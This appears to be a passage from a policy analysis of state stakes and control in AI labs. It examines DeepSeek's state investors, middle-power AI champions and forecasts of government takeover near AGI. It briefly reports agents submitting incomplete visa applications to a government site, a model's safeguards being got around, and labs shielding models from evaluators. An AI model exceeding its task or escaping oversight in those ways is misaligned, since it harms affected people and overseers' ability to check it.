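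The national AI fund seems to have stayed outside the partnership. The second round increased DeepSeek's registered capital by about 3.471 million yuan, to 19.919 million. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* gives the partnership's stake as 17.265%, which equals 3.439 million yuan of registered capital. The rest of the increase, about 32,000 yuan, is 0.16% of the company. At DeepSeek's new valuation, that is worth about 1 billion yuan, the amount the fund reportedly invested. With its earlier shares, the fund would hold about 0.4% directly.

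China Mobile's financial interest, about 1.3%, is three times the fund's, but the fund's stake could still matter more to Beijing. Chinese company law lets a direct shareholder in a company like DeepSeek attend shareholders' meetings and inspect board resolutions and financial reports. 世界新聞網 reports that investors in the partnership received only limited information. The fund can also raise objections inside the company before a decision is final, and managers have reason to listen to a shareholder backed by the central government.

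A small shareholding gives a government even more power if it comes with special rights, as the American golden share in U.S. Steel does. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Nobody has published evidence that the national AI fund has comparable rights at DeepSeek. ciw.news claims that the fund's governance role extends to DeepSeek's research plans, licensing and foreign deals, but voting rights alone wouldn't give it control over any of these, because Liang holds about 67.4% of the company directly and indirectly. That is just over the two-thirds majority that Chinese law requires for the biggest decisions, such as a merger or a change to the company's articles. Unless the fund has an unpublished veto, its formal power is mostly limited to getting information and giving its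 opinion.

DeepSeek left almost no room for negotiation. Some state investors stayed out because of the deal's structure, but the others who invested accepted terms that gave them no votes. Their acceptance fits The Cairo Review's argument, since a government that can already instruct a lab has little reason to insist on votes. But some of those who invested may have just expected to make money. Citic Securities, for instance, is also preparing DeepSeek's possible stock-market listing.

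Even a small state holding can cause problems for a lab abroad. ciw.news expected the fund's votes to strengthen foreign regulators' case that DeepSeek is aligned with the Chinese state. In October 2026 the United States banned DeepSeek from government agencies' systems, although there is no sign that the fund's votes were the reason.

### Does DeepSeek look like a national champion?

| Dimension | China and DeepSeek | Closest middle-power case |
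|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State investors have just under 5%, mostly without votes | India's expected 1–2% of Sarvam |
| Funding | About 29.5bn yuan ($4.4bn) from state investors, 19% of the two rounds | Bpifrance's investment in Mistral in form; Aramco's $2.6bn for HUMAIN in size |
| Purchasing | Beijing encourages state-owned companies to use AI; contract values not public | Aramco's planned use of HUMAIN |
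| Access | Security assessment before a public launch; the national fund's rights as a shareholder | South Korea's regular evaluations |
| Decision rights | Regulators can refuse to register a public service; informal guidance | European Commission's powers under the AI Act |

DeepSeek's ownership and funding look most like a champion arrangement. A private founder runs the company, public investors hold a minority stake, and the government hopes the company will reduce the country's dependence on foreign technology. This is roughly how India treats Sarvam and France treats Mistral. DeepSeek is much further from state ownership than Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN, even though both countries have authoritarian governments and large state investors.

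The resemblance is weaker in other ways. Sarvam needs the government's computing power, whereas DeepSeek had more willing investors than it wanted. Beijing also has several other strong labs, including those of Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, so it doesn't have to treat DeepSeek as the national supplier. Beijing's powers over model releases are broader and less predictable than those of any middle power in the table.

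### Chips or politics?

The chip shortage could explain why state investors invested. DeepSeek needs enormous sums to buy scarce chips, and Beijing needs a leading lab to make Huawei's chips useful. The state fund that finances China's chip industry is one of the national AI fund's parents, and the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT both invested in the second round.

A simpler explanation is China's political system, in which the state invests in nearly everything it considers important. According to Chen, state-affiliated investors already supplied just under 79% of committed capital in the private-equity market in 2021. The broad American controls on AI chips began only in October 2022, so they can't have caused that high share. The cause of the later rise to more than 90% is less clear. Chen links it to the retreat of Western venture capital and private wealth, but the chip controls were tightening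 at the same time.

Neither explanation fits the jump from 2% to 27% very well. China had the same political system in October as in June. Chips became more expensive, which was one reason DeepSeek doubled its target, along with fear that an AI bubble might burst. But server prices rose by only about a quarter, which would have justified raising the target from 50 billion yuan to about 63 billion. Higher chip prices also don't explain why so much of the money came from the state.

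The size of DeepSeek's second round probably explains more of the state investment. Liang supplied about 20 billion of the 51 billion yuan raised in June, so outsiders put in about 31 billion. Nearly all of the second round's 105.5 billion seems to have come from outsiders. A Chinese company that needs three times as much outside money will almost inevitably take some of it from state-owned telecoms companies, insurers and brokers, because they are among the country's largest investors.

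DeepSeek needed money for staff as well as chips. ciw.news argues that it raised its first round mainly to keep its researchers, since a market valuation lets a company offer them shares worth a known amount. Reuters gave both computing power and better employee benefits as reasons, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. A lab with plenty of chips would have faced the same competition for staff.

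Several comparisons could help show whether the chip shortage or the political system explains state investors' interest in the labs. If American export controls loosened or Huawei caught up with Nvidia, the shortage would ease, and state investors should lose interest if chips were the reason. Continued buying would point to the political system. Researchers could also look at Chinese industries without a comparable shortage, such as batteries, where China leads the world. If state investors hold similar stakes in young battery companies of similar size, the chip shortage isn't needed to explain their interest in AI. Within AI, researchers could compare labs that rent chips in foreign data centres with labs that can't.

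The terms of the investments may be the best evidence of Beijing's motives. If DeepSeek goes ahead with its listing in Shanghai, its prospectus should disclose any special rights that the national AI fund holds. A commitment to buy Huawei's chips would suggest that the chip shortage was the main concern, while a veto over senior appointments or over moving research abroad would suggest that Beijing wanted political control and would have wanted it even if chips were plentiful.

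## What changes when a lab nears AGI

DeepSeek is months behind the American leaders, and Sarvam, Mistral and HUMAIN are further behind. The forecast is about a lab that officials believe is close to AGI, and no middle-power champion has been in that position. The middle-power cases therefore cannot show how that belief, the condition that matters most, changes a government's treatment of a lab.

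Suppose the chance that a government takes decision rights over a lab is *a* + *bN*, where *N* is 1 if the lab is near AGI and 0 if it isn't. The forecaster wants the chance for a lab near AGI, which is *a* + *b*. Every middle-power case has *N* = 0, so a researcher could estimate *a* precisely from a thousand of them and still learn nothing about *b*. Giving the cases less weight, as the forecaster in the earlier worked example did, doesn't help, because it only makes her less sure of *a*.

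Only the United States and China have had labs that moved noticeably closer to AGI, and only for a few years. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in June 2026 his administration restricted Fable 5. The models became far more capable over those years, but the president also changed, so it is hard to tell how much the gain in capability alone affected policy.

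It is also unclear how near the labs are to AGI. Zvi wrote in *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of a weekly AI newsletter, that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but might not. The Cairo Review wrote in June that AI able to improve itself without human help could be less than a year away, but noted that nobody has clearly defined when such self-improvement would begin.

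### Stronger reasons and stronger labs

A government has stronger reasons to want decision rights over a lab that is near AGI. Such a lab would probably have models that can find software vulnerabilities at scale, help design weapons and speed up further AI research. The Cairo Review argues that the labs themselves strengthen the case for state control. When Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public because of its hacking ability, it conceded that some models are too dangerous for an ordinary product launch, which is the main premise behind such control.

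A rival's progress is a more ambiguous reason for a government to take control of a lab, because it makes officials want to guard the lab's secrets and get first use of its models but also reluctant to slow it down. A government could therefore take decision rights over a lab near AGI and use them mainly to speed it up.

Being close to AGI could also strengthen a lab's position with its government. Investors would pay more for its shares, so it would need less from the state. If it were well ahead of its competitors, the government would have no other supplier, and officials worried about a rival state would hesitate to disrupt the lab.

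Part of the lab's bargaining power comes from its researchers, whom a government would still need after a seizure. But Aschenbrenner expected that AI would have automated the jobs of most of a lab's employees by the time the lab had superintelligence. If he is right, a government that held the model and the data centres could do without most of the staff. The lab's bargaining power might therefore rise for several years and then fall quickly.

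Suppose that control of Tarn, the invented lab from earlier, is worth 2 to the government at first, and that taking control would do 5 in harm through lost progress, lawsuits and political trouble. With each new model, the value of control triples and the harm doubles. The value goes 2, 6, 18, 54 and the harm goes 5, 10, 20, 40, so the government takes control at the third new model. If the harm tripled too, the government would never take control. A researcher who saw only the starting point would see the government leave Tarn alone in both versions, and middle-power cases are all close to that starting point.

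| Dimension | If the government's reasons prevail | If the lab's bargaining power prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | May stay private, since giving orders doesn't require shares | Stays private, apart from any small stake the lab offers |
| Funding | The state pays for secure sites and perhaps for computing power | Private investors pay |
| Purchasing | The state has first claim on the models, without usage limits | The lab sets the price and the limits |
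| Access | Compulsory, including models still in training | Voluntary, and the lab chooses what to show |
| Decision rights | The state can block training, release or particular uses | The lab decides, perhaps after consulting officials |

Ownership is the worst dimension for telling the two apart, because a lab could stay private under either.

Both mechanisms assume that the lab wants to keep its decision rights, which recent statements by lab leaders call into question. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The same day OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. The administration was less supportive, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called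 Amodei's plan regulatory capture because big labs can absorb the costs and startups can't.

A lab might willingly give up decision rights if its competitors had to do the same, because it wouldn't fall behind them. Sacks's explanation, that the rules would keep out smaller competitors, also fits the labs' public statements. In Anthropic's case the statements are some evidence of sincerity, because it delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks without any law requiring it. Both explanations depend on the lab having serious domestic competitors, which Sarvam and Mistral mostly lack.

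### Aschenbrenner's government project

Three published forecasts deal directly with labs near AGI. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that an American government AGI project would be under way by 2028 at the latest. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He didn't think the project required government ownership. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the cloud companies.

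His evidence is mainly two episodes in which the American government moved late and then very fast. In February 2020 few officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The second episode is the atomic bomb project. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his nuclear research. In March 1941 the British government concluded that an atomic bomb was inevitable, but the responsible American committee ignored its report for months, and the full-scale American effort began only that December.

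Middle powers appear in Aschenbrenner's forecast only as partners in a coalition. He wanted Britain in it because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their part in the chip supply chain. He drew no lessons from how those governments deal with their own companies.

Both of his examples begin with a government doing very little, so a quiet year can't refute him. No such project had appeared by early December 2026, but his forecast runs to the end of 2028. The year's events do count against one step in his argument, which is that frightening demonstrations, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems, would push Washington towards a project. Several incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop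 on the Beat’* (2026), Washington considered making labs report incidents in response.

*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the September accord as a light approach that the White House chose despite growing safety concerns. On the day of the accord, Trump also told the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Officials can evidently talk about superintelligence every day without taking over the labs, although the new term may be mostly branding. The incidents may also have been too mild to test Aschenbrenner's claim.

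He was probably wrong that a government project would need Congress's money. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he noted that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of GDP at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. Five American technology companies are investing seven times that amount in 2026. Private investment doesn't remove his other reasons for a government project, especially protection against Chinese espionage.

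### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, one imagined future centred on OpenBrain, a fictional American lab whose rivals are three to nine months behind. When officials first discuss nationalizing OpenBrain in February 2027, the president's advisers tell him that doing so would destroy what makes the company productive. He adds security requirements to its defence contract instead. After Chinese spies steal a model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

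In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House has a contingency plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from the trailing labs and give them to OpenBrain, the leading lab, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In October, a leaked memo about a dangerous model leads to a joint committee of company managers and government officials. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the government combines the leading American projects.

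Both mechanisms are at work here. Officials have growing reason to intervene, but OpenBrain's value and its employees limit what officials do to the company. The planned seizure targets the labs that are behind, which are easier to replace. Its legal basis would be uncertain. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* says a literal reading of the act appears to allow a government project to monopolize computing resources, but that people dispute whether this is feasible, particularly without approval from Congress or the courts.

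Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on trends in AI, feedback from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played out possible futures. Such exercises help find moves that a single author would overlook. But the players aren't the officials who will make the decisions, and they don't face the consequences.

The scenario has so far been most clearly wrong about China. In the story, Beijing begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, and a collective led by one company soon controls almost half the country's AI computing power. At about that time, state investors were actually buying small, mostly nonvoting stakes in DeepSeek. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest, but they based that confidence on trends in computing and algorithms, which are easier to extrapolate than politics. They also presented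 the story as one of many possible futures and later lengthened their timelines.

The US government, by contrast, has already gone further in one respect than the government in the scenario. OpenBrain releases a cheap model there in July 2027 although early tests suggest it could help amateurs make biological weapons, and the government doesn't stop it. In June 2026 the actual US government restricted Fable 5 because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, though Anthropic thought the problem was limited.

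Britain, a middle power, appears in the scenario as a warning. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company. It keeps its best models for its own research, so the British government learns nothing about them.

### The Cairo Review's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review forecasts a gradual escalation in the United States. The government would first demand visibility through reporting, evaluations and security rules, then require its permission for some training runs and releases. It would then integrate the labs into its own operations, with classified development and priority access to computing power. Seizure would become a serious option only if all of this failed or a crisis occurred. The most likely result, according to the journal, is an arrangement like the defence industry's,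 with private owners, security clearances and government priority in an emergency.

Its triggers for harsher measures are below, paired by type.

| Type of trigger | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model crosses a recognized threshold in hacking, biology, AI research or strategic planning | American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with different priorities |
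| Loss of control | Officials learn of a training run or jump in ability too late, or can't evaluate it | Labs use foreign computing power or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable |
| Dependence | Military operations come to rely on frontier models | One lab becomes indispensable and resists guidance |
| Outside shock | A Chinese breakthrough, a loophole for offshore computing, or a rival's military use of frontier models | A crisis over Taiwan, military confrontation, or sanctions that threaten computing power |
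| Incident | None listed separately | Serious misuse, social instability or uncontrolled political information |

Even then, according to the journal, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions rather than formal seizure. The journal describes the capability trigger as perhaps the most important one for Beijing, so an American breakthrough could set off Chinese measures, which Washington might in turn see as a shock. Middle powers aren't racing one another to AGI, so their cases include no similar chain of reactions.

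The journal supports its forecast with American disputes and Chinese policy documents, and it doesn't discuss any middle-power champion. Its stages describe 2026 reasonably well, except for their order. Washington restricted a release in June, and by then Anthropic already had engineers working inside the National Security Agency. In October, Jay Clayton was still only considering compulsory incident reports. So the government began on permission and integration before it had secured visibility, which suggests that it uses whatever power is available when a problem arises.

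The journal treats Mythos as an early version of the first trigger. Military dependence on frontier models is growing, but the Pentagon could still replace Anthropic. After the Fable 5 restriction, the journal predicted pressure for new government powers. That pressure built, partly from the labs, but Ya Libnan reported in early December that Congress had passed no new laws since Amodei's first appeal in September. The forecast is difficult to score because it gives no dates or probabilities for the later stages.

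### If a lab fails instead

A government might also take over a lab because the lab runs out of money. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier proposed this in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They point out that frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give similar ones away. If investors lose faith, they want Congress to turn the two companies' research into national laboratories, with researchers on civil-service pay, and run the companies' data centres like public utilities.

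Anthropic's high valuation at its stock-market debut in November suggests the opposite. The proposal also has little to do with AGI, which Schneier and Sanders consider a fanciful goal. It differs from calls for nationalization based on the dangers of AI. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants to expropriate the companies because of those dangers and says he would never bail them out.

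Middle-power cases tell us more about the effects of financial weakness than about AGI, because some champions have been financially weak and others haven't. When Aleph Alpha couldn't keep up with larger rivals, Germany didn't nationalize it, and the company agreed to be sold to Cohere. Aramco's payment to HUMAIN may have been a kind of rescue. A researcher could collect more cases and compare how governments treated weak and strong champions.

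Schneier and Sanders cite public AI labs in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. These show that a government can run an AI lab, but none began as a failing company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The rescues of General Motors and AIG are better evidence of what Washington would do. Both were temporary, so an American rescue of a lab might not last as long as Schneier and Sanders want.

A lab could also be both near AGI and short of money, if its computing bills grew faster than its revenue. The government would then have strong reasons to intervene, and the lab would be unable to refuse. The closest historical parallel is Britain's purchase of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which was strategically valuable and needed capital.

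### Which findings could survive

A finding about middle powers can still apply to a lab near AGI if its causes would still operate there. This has to be checked separately for each of the five dimensions.

Middle powers' arrangements with their AI champions tell us almost nothing about who will hold *decision rights* when a lab nears AGI. Middle-power governments have had no champion near AGI to restrain, so their inaction is weak evidence of what a frightened government would do.

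*Funding* is little better as a predictor, because a lab near AGI would probably not need the public money that many middle-power champions rely on. Findings about public funding would be relevant if the lab were failing.

For *ownership*, we can learn little from the number of governments that hold shares, but evidence about how shareholding affects regulators could still apply near AGI, because the temptation to be lenient would remain. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump already describes public ownership as a "partnership in this revolution".

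The middle-power cases could even become more relevant to *purchasing* as a lab nears AGI. If one lab reached AGI well before the others, it would be as hard for Washington to replace as Sarvam would be for India.

Findings about *access* are the most likely to still hold when a lab nears AGI. Britain tests models by agreement with the labs, usually before release. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* describes similar evaluations before deployment by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither kind of agreement is much use if a lab keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build the next one. That loophole depends on how the agreement defines deployment, so either government could face it. Researchers can look for it now by asking whether Britain's institute sees models before the labs use them in their own research. Amodei's November proposal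 would partly close the loophole in the United States, with a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a new model to develop its successor.
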